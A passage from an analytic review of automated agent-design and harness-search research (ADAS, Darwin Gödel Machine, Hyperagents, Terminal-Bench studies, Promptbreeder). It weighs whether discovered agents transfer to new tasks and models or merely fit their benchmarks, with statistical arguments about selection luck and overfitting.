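The comparison did not control for the number of model calls. Among the hand-designed agents, chain-of-thought makes one call, the sampling agent draws five answers, and the refining agent revises its answer up to five times. Some discovered agents make many more calls. A science agent from the same project, whose code the paper prints, makes 21: four experts answer, three critics review each answer, four calls produce revisions, and one makes the final decision. The best agent on ARC's visual puzzles can make 41. But a math agent called Verified Multimodal Agent makes only three: it describes the problem visually, checks the description and solves the problem. The extra calls may explain part of the transferred gain. If a discovered pattern consists of calling the model more often, it would be a general method,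 but one that uses more compute.

Test scores may also have influenced which agents Hu and colleagues transferred. They chose the three ARC agents by test score, but for MGSM they say only that they transferred the "top 3". Choosing by MGSM test scores would inflate the agents' results on MGSM but would not by itself inflate their results on DROP or MMLU, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to unrelated ones. If the best agents from the searches on DROP and MMLU were also chosen by test score, the gains in the denominator of $R$ are somewhat too large, and the retained shares are too small.

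A bigger problem is that the tasks are so similar. MGSM contains GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers. Moving from MGSM to GSM8K or GSM-Hard therefore changes the language or the arithmetic but not the kind of problem. However, the gain was larger on GSM8K, which is in English, than on MGSM, and this rules out the narrow explanation that the agents had merely found a good way to handle several languages.

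*Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, an independent commentary, points out that MGSM has only 250 problems, each in ten languages. If Hu and colleagues drew their 128 search questions and 800 test questions at random, nearly every problem in the search set would also appear in the test set in another language. The meta agent saw only scores, not questions, so it is very unlikely to have memorized answers, but the overlap would make the in-domain gain a weaker test than it appears.

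The same commentary calls the choice of benchmarks odd and describes DROP as math word problems with more emphasis on reading. The DROP example given to the meta agent supports this description, since it lists the numbers of immigrants of several nationalities in Bahrain and asks which two are equal. The math agents may therefore have done well on DROP either because GPT-3.5 makes correctable slips there, as the general-methods view holds, or because DROP resembles math. Both explanations also predict little gain on GPQA, so telling them apart would require a subject with many correctable slips and little arithmetic.

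All eight benchmarks also consist of single questions, scored by comparing a short final answer with a reference. Hu and colleagues list multi-step tasks in complex environments as a future extension. Since the standard of success never changed, these results don't show how the agents would perform under a different one, and they can't distinguish an agent that contains generally useful methods from one that is good at producing correct short answers.

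### Coding agents across benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues tested this view on longer tasks with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. They ran one search on SWE-bench, where an agent fixes problems in existing Python projects and often has to change several files. They ran another on Polyglot, where it mostly writes single-file solutions in several programming languages. Then they tried each search's best agent on the other benchmark.

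The agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent and 30.7 percent for the best agent from the Polyglot search. Its gain of 14.7 points was 89 percent of the 16.5 points gained by searching on Polyglot itself. In the other direction, the agent from the Polyglot search solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent and 50.0 percent for the agent from the SWE-bench search. Its gain of 4.5 points was 15 percent of the 30 points gained by searching on SWE-bench itself. On a sample of 200 tasks, the size used for the main SWE-bench results, 4.5 points would be nine tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

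Zhang and colleagues conclude from both results that their system acquired general skill rather than overfitting or exploiting peculiarities of a benchmark. The first result supports that conclusion well, but the second gives it little support.

Part of the asymmetry may come from what each benchmark requires. The SWE-bench search produced tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing specific text, where the starting agent could only view or replace whole files. It also added repeated attempts, with a model call to choose among them. An agent that can handle large projects has what it needs for small ones. Handling large files better does less to raise scores on small exercises, so a search on those exercises is less likely to develop that ability, and its agent may lack something essential on SWE-bench. If so, methods transfer better from demanding tasks to simpler ones than the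 reverse.

The SWE-bench tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot tests used o3-mini, so an agent moved to the other benchmark also ran on a different model. Even on Polyglot, the Polyglot agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 1.3 points. Its poor result on SWE-bench may therefore be due as much to the model as to the tasks.

These gains also have a different baseline from those in ADAS. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Improvements over it can include features that any careful engineer would have added. Those features are no less general for that, but a high retained share is easier to reach against this baseline than against the best human-built agent.

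In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the programming language and little else. They ran a search on only the Python tasks in Polyglot and tested the resulting agent on tasks in other languages, such as C++ and Rust. It performed comparably to an agent from a search on all the languages, doing somewhat worse on the other languages and slightly better on Python. It also clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider, a coding agent that its developer had improved against this benchmark for over a year.

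This is good evidence that the search found more than tricks for Python. It is also to be expected, because the search makes changes like better ways to view files, edit text and retry a failed solution. These don't depend on the language, and the executor can already write C++ and Rust. However, the tasks still come from one benchmark and share the same layout and way of deciding success.

### Harnesses that learn from the new task

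Some artifacts transfer to new tasks because they contain a procedure for adapting. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that sorts texts into categories, using three datasets covering criminal charges in Chinese legal cases, diseases matched to symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a molecule. The best harness averaged 48.6 percent on test questions from those datasets, 7.7 points more than Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the best hand-designed system in the comparison. On nine datasets not used in the search, including product reviews, banking queries and financial news, the harness averaged 73.1 percent and ACE averaged 70.2.

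The harness's lead over ACE shrank from 7.7 points on the original datasets to 2.9 on the nine new ones, but the new datasets were much easier. The harness made 13 percent fewer errors than ACE on the original datasets and 10 percent fewer on the new ones, so by that measure most of its advantage survived. This measure differs from the retained share in ADAS, because Lee and colleagues ran no search on the new datasets to show how much it could gain there.

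The harness's results relative to ACE also varied considerably by dataset. It scored more than 12 points higher on classifying the purpose of scientific citations and 12 points higher on predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Those two datasets account for nearly all of its average lead. It scored 7 points lower on labeling numbers in financial reports. Its advantage over a simpler method, a prompt with 32 worked examples, was more consistent. The harness beat that prompt on eight of the nine datasets, by an average of 3.5 points.

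The harness's code explains why it can work on categories it has never met. It keeps a memory of labeled examples from whatever dataset it is working on. For each new text, it builds a prompt in three parts:

1. a list of the possible labels;
2. the most relevant remembered example for each label;
3. pairs of very similar examples that have different labels, so that the model can see where one category ends and the next begins.

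The search had not used any of the nine datasets, but the harness received labeled examples from each before answering. ACE and the prompts with worked examples received them too, so the comparison is fair. The result concerns a method of learning from examples and would not extend to a task without labeled examples.

Another search by Lee and colleagues produced a more specialized program, which chooses solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 to show a model working on olympiad mathematics. It looks for keywords that identify a question as combinatorics, geometry or number theory, and uses different rules for choosing examples for each. On 200 new problems, it raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, the model used to select the program, from 47.6 to 50.6 percent. An ordinary keyword search over the same collection reached 48.9 percent, so 1.3 of the 3 points can be gained without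 the discovered rules. The rules may account for the other 1.7 points, but rules for geometry questions have no obvious use outside mathematics.

In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench-2 for both the search and the final scores. They justify this as an attempt to discover a better harness for a difficult public benchmark, and they checked the code for text specific to particular tasks. The search's main discovery was to give the model a list of the installed software, available memory and files before it starts work, which sounds useful on almost any computer. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor, the harness solved 76.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 74.7 percent for the hand-built agent it extended. Because the search used all 89 tasks, this difference is no evidence that the harness would also do better on other tasks.

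### Transferring the designer

A search may find a better general method for designing agents, rather than a generally useful agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hyperagents* by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The evaluator and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

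Researchers ran the search on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they wrote a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible, without practice. The starting agent scored 0.060 on that test, and the best discovered agents had a median score of 0.372. Using the height measure directly as the reward scored 0.348. The discovered agents' rewards almost always made the robot jump, whereas a less successful design would leave it standing tall.

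This is one of the few transfer tests in which the goal of the task changed. The agents wrote rewards for the newly described behavior, whereas agents whose objective was to make robots walk would have written another walking reward. This result fits the general-methods view, but it also fits the possibility that the evaluator had always rewarded following the description. The robot and the simulator also stayed the same. Over many rounds, the agents had built up notes on which variables the simulator accepts, and the starting agent's rewards had often failed because they used invalid ones. Some of the gain therefore came from knowledge of that simulator.

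The result was different when Zhang and colleagues moved five hyperagents from these two jobs to a less similar one, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. Their median score was initially 0.0. The researchers then froze each hyperagent's meta agent and had it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The best of these had a median score of 0.630. The original meta agent, starting from the original task agent, still had a median of 0.0 after 50 rounds.

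To find out which part of the program had made the difference, they transferred the parts separately:

| Transferred from the earlier search | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to general methods that the meta agents had written into their own code. One was to keep a record of scores that showed whether recent changes had helped. Another was to keep a record of what earlier versions had got wrong, such as a paper reviewer that had become too harsh. These methods are useful for improving almost any program. The finished paper reviewers and reward writers were useless as graders until the search resumed with scores from the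 new task.

The zeros exaggerate the contrast, however. The starting task agent scored 0.0 on grading because its answers were not in the required format and it had no code to fix this. GPT-3.5's poor science scores in ADAS may reflect missing knowledge, but a zero here doesn't mean that the model couldn't grade mathematics. Any improvement had to start with getting the format right, and the original meta agent usually failed to get its task agents that far. Much of the 0.630 gain could come from meeting the format requirement.

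A longer experiment supports this more modest interpretation. Zhang and colleagues ran the full search on grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents keep changing themselves. The search reached a median of 0.640 when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original hyperagent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred methods made the search faster, but a search without them caught up after enough rounds on the new task.

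## The view that search mostly fits the benchmark

A search can raise its scores without finding a method that works elsewhere. The winning agent or prompt may have scored well by luck, or it may contain facts about the scoring tasks or habits that help throughout one benchmark but nowhere else. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark can reveal luck and memorized facts, but not habits that suit the whole benchmark. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), earlier studies found that the gains from harness search shrink markedly or vanish on new tasks.

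### How far luck can raise the best score

Suppose a search writes 25 candidates, each of which would solve 10 percent of puzzles in the long run, and scores each one independently on 20 puzzles. A typical candidate solves two. If $F(m)$ is the binomial probability that a candidate solves at most $m$ puzzles, the chance that all 25 solve at most $m$ is $F(m)^{25}$, and the expected number solved by the best candidate is

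$$\sum_{m=0}^{19}\left(1-F(m)^{25}\right)\approx 4.96$$

The best candidate will therefore score about 25 percent on average, two and a half times its true accuracy. Even though all the candidates are equally accurate, a chart of the best score so far would appear to show progress, rising from 10 percent after the first candidate to 18 percent after the fifth and 25 percent after the last.

The ARC search in ADAS had these dimensions, with 25 rounds and 20 validation puzzles, but Hu and colleagues ran each agent on the puzzles five times. Let $p_x$ be an agent's chance of solving puzzle $x$. With $k$ attempts at each of $n$ puzzles, the variance of its score is

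$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{k}\right)$$

Repeats reduce only the second term, which comes from the executor's randomness, and not the first, which comes from the choice of puzzles. If every agent had a 10 percent chance of solving every puzzle, five repeats would be as good as scoring each agent once on 100 puzzles, and the best of 25 agents would score about 16 percent on average. If each agent always solved its own random tenth of the puzzles and always failed the rest, repeats would change nothing, and the best agent would still average 25 percent. The real search was between these extremes. Its agents also faced the same puzzles and often shared a design, so their scores were probably correlated, which reduces how much of the winner's lead comes from luck.

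The same calculation applies to the test scores. Hu and colleagues ran all the discovered agents on 60 test puzzles, again five times each. If all 25 were only as good as the best hand-designed agent, which scored 8.0 percent, the highest of their scores would still average between 11 and 15.5 percent, depending on how much the repeats reduced the noise. The best reported score was 13.7 percent, within that range, so the lead on that test is weak evidence of a better agent. However, one of the three agents chosen for transfer kept a clear lead when stronger models ran it, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

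How much luck matters depends on how much the candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula from animal breeding. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and $e$ the standard deviation of the measurement errors that differ from one candidate to the next. On average, the share of the winner's measured advantage over its round that is real is

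$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If true quality varies by 2 points and the errors by 8, only 6 percent of the advantage is real. In the experiments with 16 scored items, the real share ranged from 1 to 51 percent.

Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites a round, and measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items. In the experiments they had planned in advance, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the search reused 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. The real gains varied much more, so an inflated score can accompany either a large improvement or none. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, the smaller of two models gained 13.7 points in held-out accuracy even with 16 items. On Banking77, where it sorts bank customers' queries, its score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points, but its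 held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start.

The prompt optimizer GEPA showed the same pattern. With 16 validation items, the gains measured on those items were 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so this bias does not affect them. All of these experiments concern instructions for answering single questions. Agents doing long tasks vary more from one attempt to the next, which would make the overstatement of gains larger if the true differences between candidates stayed the same.

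### A limit on luck, and how adaptive search weakens it

If the candidates exist before anyone draws the tasks, there is a simple limit on how far luck can go. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one candidate's score on $n$ independent tasks exceeds its true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that any of $N$ candidates does so is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's score exceeds its true mean by more than

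$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 25 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 39 points with 20 tasks and 4 points with 2,000. The number of candidates matters much less. Increasing it from 25 to 2,500 with 2,000 tasks raises the limit only to about 5 points.

This limit makes luck an unlikely explanation for ADAS's result on the math benchmark MGSM. ADAS wrote the agents without using test scores, so the formula applies. With 30 discovered agents, seven hand-designed ones and 800 test questions, the limit is 6.4 points, but the best discovered agent led by 14.4. Even if MGSM's translated repeats made the 800 questions equivalent to only 250 independent ones, the limit would be 11.5 points.

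The formula does not apply to scores on the search set, because the proposer writes later candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that standard statistical theory assumes a procedure chosen before the data are collected. Its example is the competition site Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit models for scoring on the same test set. Kaggle then scores the best entries on fresh data, which often reveals substantial overfitting.

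The limit can fail badly. In an extreme hypothetical case, a program answers 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a stored list. The search starts with a random list, flips one answer at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the score. After 2,001 candidates, the program answers every question correctly, but it will get only half of any new questions right. Its score is 50 points too high, while the limit for 2,001 candidates written in advance would be about 5 points. The search needs only the total scores to do this, not the questions themselves.

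One fix is to count every candidate the search could have written. If the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance and it learns only how many of the $n$ tasks each candidate solved, each round has $n+1$ possible results. The candidate in round 25 could therefore be any of up to $(n+1)^{24}$. Using the total number of possible candidates as $N$ gives a valid limit, because the set of possible candidates does not depend on which tasks are drawn. With 2,000 tasks, the limit rises from 4 points to about 22. With 20 tasks, it exceeds 100 points and is useless.

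*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses a related approach, based on description length, to derive general limits on overfitting. These limits describe the worst case, and a real search may overfit far less. But when a proposer reads complete logs, the number of possible replies can be so large that counting them gives no useful limit. Scoring the finished artifact on fresh tasks avoids this problem.

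Both versions of the limit compare a sample of tasks with the source of that sample. They do not cover other benchmarks, so they cannot detect a habit such as rounding every result, which helps only on benchmarks where all the answers are whole numbers.

### The Terminal-Bench experiments

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether harness search does more than fit its benchmark. They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with unit tests (small programs that check the result) to decide success. The executors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The search method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a proposer studies reports on earlier runs and edits the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that looks for ready-made harnesses for the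 benchmark. Every method started from the same minimal harness, with one command-line tool, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the starting harness and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness, but gives each attempt a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution tries five successive harnesses on all the tasks and returns one harness for general use.
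- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | No unit tests available | Unit tests available | Unit tests available, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
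| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

When the search and the final evaluation shared tasks and unit tests, harness evolution raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. Parallel sampling reached 82.0 percent without changing the harness.

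This comparison is less fair than the equal budgets suggest. Parallel sampling uses the unit tests to pick a passing attempt, so it succeeds whenever any of its five attempts does, while the evolved harness gets only one. Counting any success among evolution's five attempts raises its score to 79.0 percent, three points below parallel sampling's 82 percent. An evolved harness can also be reused on a new task with one attempt and no unit tests, whereas parallel sampling needs five more attempts and can match its earlier score only if someone supplies tests for that task.

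The result shows that a higher score on the search tasks is poor evidence of better design, since the same information and computation can raise scores more without any redesign. Whether resampling would be better than a good harness in later use remains untested. In the runs without unit tests, which are closer to ordinary use, the model chose among its own answers, and parallel sampling also came out ahead. Harness evolution ended slightly below the starting harness in those runs, mainly because GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent.

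Wang and colleagues then split the tasks, running the search on 45, using 10 more to choose among the resulting harnesses, and testing the chosen one on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0. The average was 63.2 percent before and after. Doubling the search budget for Opus gave 63.0 percent, no better than the starting harness.

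Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encode shortcuts for particular tasks and that the method seems prone to severe overfitting. Their results support a weaker conclusion. With 34 held-out tasks and scores averaged over two runs, a single attempt is worth about 1.5 points, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini amount to roughly one attempt each. If all 204 attempts with each harness were independent, the standard error of the difference between harnesses would be 4.8 points. It is probably smaller, because both harnesses were tested on the same tasks, but a true gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

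The gain on the shared tasks was only 2.1 points. GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged starting harness differed by more than that between the two experiments (59.4 and 56.9 percent). An overfitted harness does well on its search tasks and loses that advantage on others, but here there was little advantage to lose. The doubled budget provides better evidence of overfitting, since Opus gained 5.1 points when the search and evaluation shared tasks and lost 0.3 points on the held-out tasks. However, that result covers only one model and 34 tasks.

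The edits do not settle whether the search fit the benchmark. During harness evolution, the proposer usually began with advice such as producing the required files early, copying fragile data before changing it, and rechecking the task's constraints. Later it added code that tracked the remaining turns or stopped the agent from finishing without its output. These edits would make sense on most command-line tasks. The memorized fixes that Wang and colleagues print, such as the right version of a package for one task, come from harness scaling, which writes a harness for a single task, so storing such facts is to be expected. The flat held-out score may therefore reflect sensible general advice that made little difference.

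### Overfitting, or little to improve

Wang and colleagues suggest something similar. A command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks these models can solve, so the remaining failures may come from the models' reasoning. The models' developers may also have trained them for Terminal-Bench. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found that revising the harness clearly helped on long games, which leave more room for improvement.

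Other results suggest that the outcome depends on the model and the search method as well as the benchmark. *Raven* (2026) reports that another search system, HarnessBank, improved Qwen3.6-27B's held-out scores on seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, the close predecessor of the version Wang and colleagues used. A harness may have more to correct when the model is weaker, although GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' study, gained nothing on the held-out tasks.

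*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows partial overfitting more clearly, because AHE achieved a larger gain in its experiments. The executor, GPT-5.4, worked on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 50 used for the search and the other 450 for testing. The table compares AHE with successive versions of the paper's own method.

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Share of the gain kept |
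|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 | – |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 | 34% |
| New method, with task-specific edits barred | 62.0 | 58.4 | 85% |
| The same, plus the agent's own reports of difficulties | 66.0 | 55.8 | 35% |
| The same, with tools and instructions revised separately, then merged | 66.0 | 60.4 | 73% |

AHE kept about a third of its gain on new tasks. The new method, which barred any edit that named a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair, kept most of its gain. The last two harnesses scored the same on the search tasks but differed by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks, so the search score could not show which was better.

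Although the held-out set is large, the standard error of a difference between two harnesses would be about 3 points with one attempt per task. The full method's held-out gain of 8.8 points is therefore well supported, while AHE's 3.1 points could be chance. The results favor the view that the search finds both useful changes and task-specific ones, and that the rules for accepting edits affect the proportions.

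Much larger gains can also carry over to held-out tasks. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, evolved a separate harness for each of three families of tasks in BabaIsAI, a text-based puzzle game, and withheld a fifth of the tasks in each family. Average progress on the withheld tasks rose from 3 to 98 percent in one family, from 18 to 100 in another, and from 0 to 36 in a third, which required several steps of crafting. Memorized answers could not produce these results. But tasks within a family share their rules, so a harness can do well on the withheld tasks and still be fitted to its benchmark. Zhou interprets the evolved harnesses as capturing the structure of a family rather than solutions that would work everywhere.

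Wang and colleagues' study counts against the claim that harness search routinely finds generally useful methods. Their search used capable models, real unit tests and a separate validation set, yet it produced no detectable improvement on new tasks from its own benchmark. The study also weakens the evidence from searches whose final scores come from the same tasks used in the search, as in Lee and colleagues' work on the command-line harness from *Meta-Harness*.

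Wang and colleagues' result leaves open how the same search would do with more tasks or a different selection of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *HarnessCompass*, argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that a search procedure should be judged by its average performance on new tasks, taken over all the sets of tasks that might have guided it. Wang and colleagues divided their 89 tasks in only one way, so their estimate of that average is rough. Their result also doesn't explain away the large lead that ADAS's math agents kept on GSM8K, which wasn't used to score agents during the search.

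## The view that the underlying language models govern

A prompt affects an agent's behavior only through the language model that executes it, and the search leaves that model's learned parameters unchanged. The model's training covered far more subjects and situations than any search set. When a task is unlike the scored ones, most of the agent's behavior may therefore come from that training, and the search may have done little more than select which of the model's existing abilities to use. Fernando and colleagues similarly describe Promptbreeder as a mechanism for extracting knowledge that the model already has.

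Researchers can test this idea by changing the executor while keeping the tasks, the evaluator and the artifact the same. If the gain then disappears, the score alone can't explain how the artifact behaves.

### What a prompt can specify

Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION" prompt, which scored 83.9 percent on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, shows how short an effective prompt can be. The second of its two task-prompts was empty, and the word "SOLUTION" doesn't explain how to do arithmetic or read a word problem. A plausible explanation is that textbooks usually put the heading "Solution" before a worked answer, so a model trained on such text continues with one. The prompt would then select a kind of response, and the model would supply the steps, the arithmetic and everyday facts such as the number of eggs in a dozen. The surrounding program also makes a separate call for the final answer and limits it to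 five tokens, so the prompt doesn't have to include a request for a short answer.

Wording still made a large difference. With the same model, two prompts that ask for a plan and then a step-by-step solution scored 59.0 and 60.5 percent, more than 20 points lower. But it is hard to predict from a prompt's meaning how well it will work with a particular model. On the arithmetic set AddSub, the second prompt of the winning pair was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." That pair scored 87.8 percent, compared with 72.4 and 74.4 for the planning prompts.

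The same words can also work well with one model and badly with another. The more detailed planning prompt scored 92.2 percent on AddSub with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 74.4 with PaLM 2-L. On SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the order reversed, with 75.7 percent for text-davinci-003 and 86.3 for PaLM 2-L. (PaLM 2-L faced only half of each set.)

A prompt can specify much more when it contains information the model lacks. Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts for labeling hate speech in a collection of online texts. The prompts list criteria, including whether a text makes negative generalizations about a group, and add that satire may not count. They scored 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for a one-sentence instruction. People disagree about where hate speech begins, so a model can't infer from its general knowledge which definition the labelers used.

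Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, tested prompts for addition in base 8, where 5 + 6 is written 13. When explicitly instructed to add in base 8, the executor model got 17 percent of the test questions right, or 28 percent after a search had improved the wording. In another search, the proposer model saw only examples and had to guess the rule. It proposed adding the numbers normally, then adding 2 if both were below 50 and 22 otherwise. This rule is wrong in general, but the executor scored 37 percent with it. The executor did better with simple steps it could carry out than with an instruction to use a skill it had not mastered.

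### The same agent with another model

Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the executor when searching for ARC agents. They then ran the three best agents with three other models, including the version of GPT-4 that had written them. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 (used in the search) | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-designed* | | | | |
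| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Five samples, combined | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Debate | 4.0 | 1.7 | 19.0 | 24.7 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Deliberately varied answers, combined | 7.0 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 31.7 |
| *Discovered* | | | | |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
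| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Structured Feedback and Ensemble led with GPT-3.5, but with both Claude models it fell behind Self-Refine, a simple hand-designed agent that criticizes and revises its own answer. Dynamic Memory and Refinement came last of the three with GPT-3.5 but first with every other model.

The one-point gap between first and third with GPT-3.5 amounts to 3 attempts out of 300, too few to establish an order, so the reversal is less striking than it looks. The change in each agent's lead over the best hand-designed agent is more informative. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble agent led by 5.7 points with GPT-3.5 and trailed by 0.6 with Sonnet, while the lead of the Dynamic Memory and Refinement agent grew from 4.7 points to 9.0. The two agents had effectively tied with GPT-3.5 but were 9.6 points apart with Sonnet on the same puzzles, though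 that gap is uncertain because the 300 attempts covered only 60 puzzles.

The model affects these scores more than the design does. Averaged over the eight designs, scores range from 5.5 percent with Haiku to 34.3 percent with Sonnet. Averaged over the four models, they range from 12.4 percent for debate to 26.9 percent for Dynamic Memory and Refinement. How much a design helps also depends on the model. Self-Refine beat plain chain-of-thought by 0.7 points with GPT-3.5 and by 14.0 points with Sonnet.

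Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is worse at evaluating and refining answers, so it needs elaborate feedback, while more advanced models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. The Self-Refine scores fit this explanation, but Haiku's results don't, because it solved fewer of these puzzles than GPT-3.5 on average and still did best with the simpler agent.

The paper's code for Structured Feedback and Ensemble suggests another explanation. Before each revision, the program gathers the comments from the simulated reviewer and the experts, splits them into single words, removes duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The step was meant to avoid redundancy, but it gives the executor a jumble of words instead of sentences, so a stronger executor may gain little from the comments.

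Zhang and colleagues made similar swaps with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The table gives the percentage of coding tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent found by the search on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Executor | Starting agent | Discovered agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
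| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, all three models scored about 20 percent with the starting agent, probably because its crude editing tool held them all back. With the discovered harness, which had better tools, their scores differed by up to 26.5 points, so how much the harness helped depended on the model.

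On Polyglot, less than a tenth of the gain remained when the discovered agent ran on either of the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting agent did slightly better than o3-mini with the discovered one, so changing the model raised the score slightly more than the search did. The search may have corrected failings in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points on Polyglot could easily be due to chance.

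Prompts seem to transfer less well than tools. Ye and colleagues tried prompts tuned for text-davinci-003 on three small open models and found no consistent benefit. They also found that wording mattered less after a model upgrade. When text-davinci-003 replaced its predecessor, accuracy on GSM8K with the prompt "Let's think step by step" rose from 40.7 to 60.9 percent, and the advantage of another wording shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6. Their own search then added 3.1 points, much less than the gain of about 20 from the new model.

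### Whether the model uses what the search wrote

These executors are all old models, and none of these experiments varied the proposer and the executor separately. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, varied them separately, using newer models. In their system, a proposer reads the records of an agent's runs and writes skills, which are short procedures that the executor can load when a task requires them. The system adds each update to the harness without comparing it with other candidates, so the experiment measures how well models write and use a harness without any effect from selection by score.

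The table shows each executor's pass rate before any updates and its largest gain, in percentage points, with any of three proposers. The last two columns are for SkillsBench only. They give the share of runs in which the executor loaded at least one skill, and the share of those runs in which a language model judged that the executor followed the skill.

| Executor | SWE-bench: before | Gain | SkillsBench: before | Gain | Loaded a skill | Followed it once loaded |
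|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

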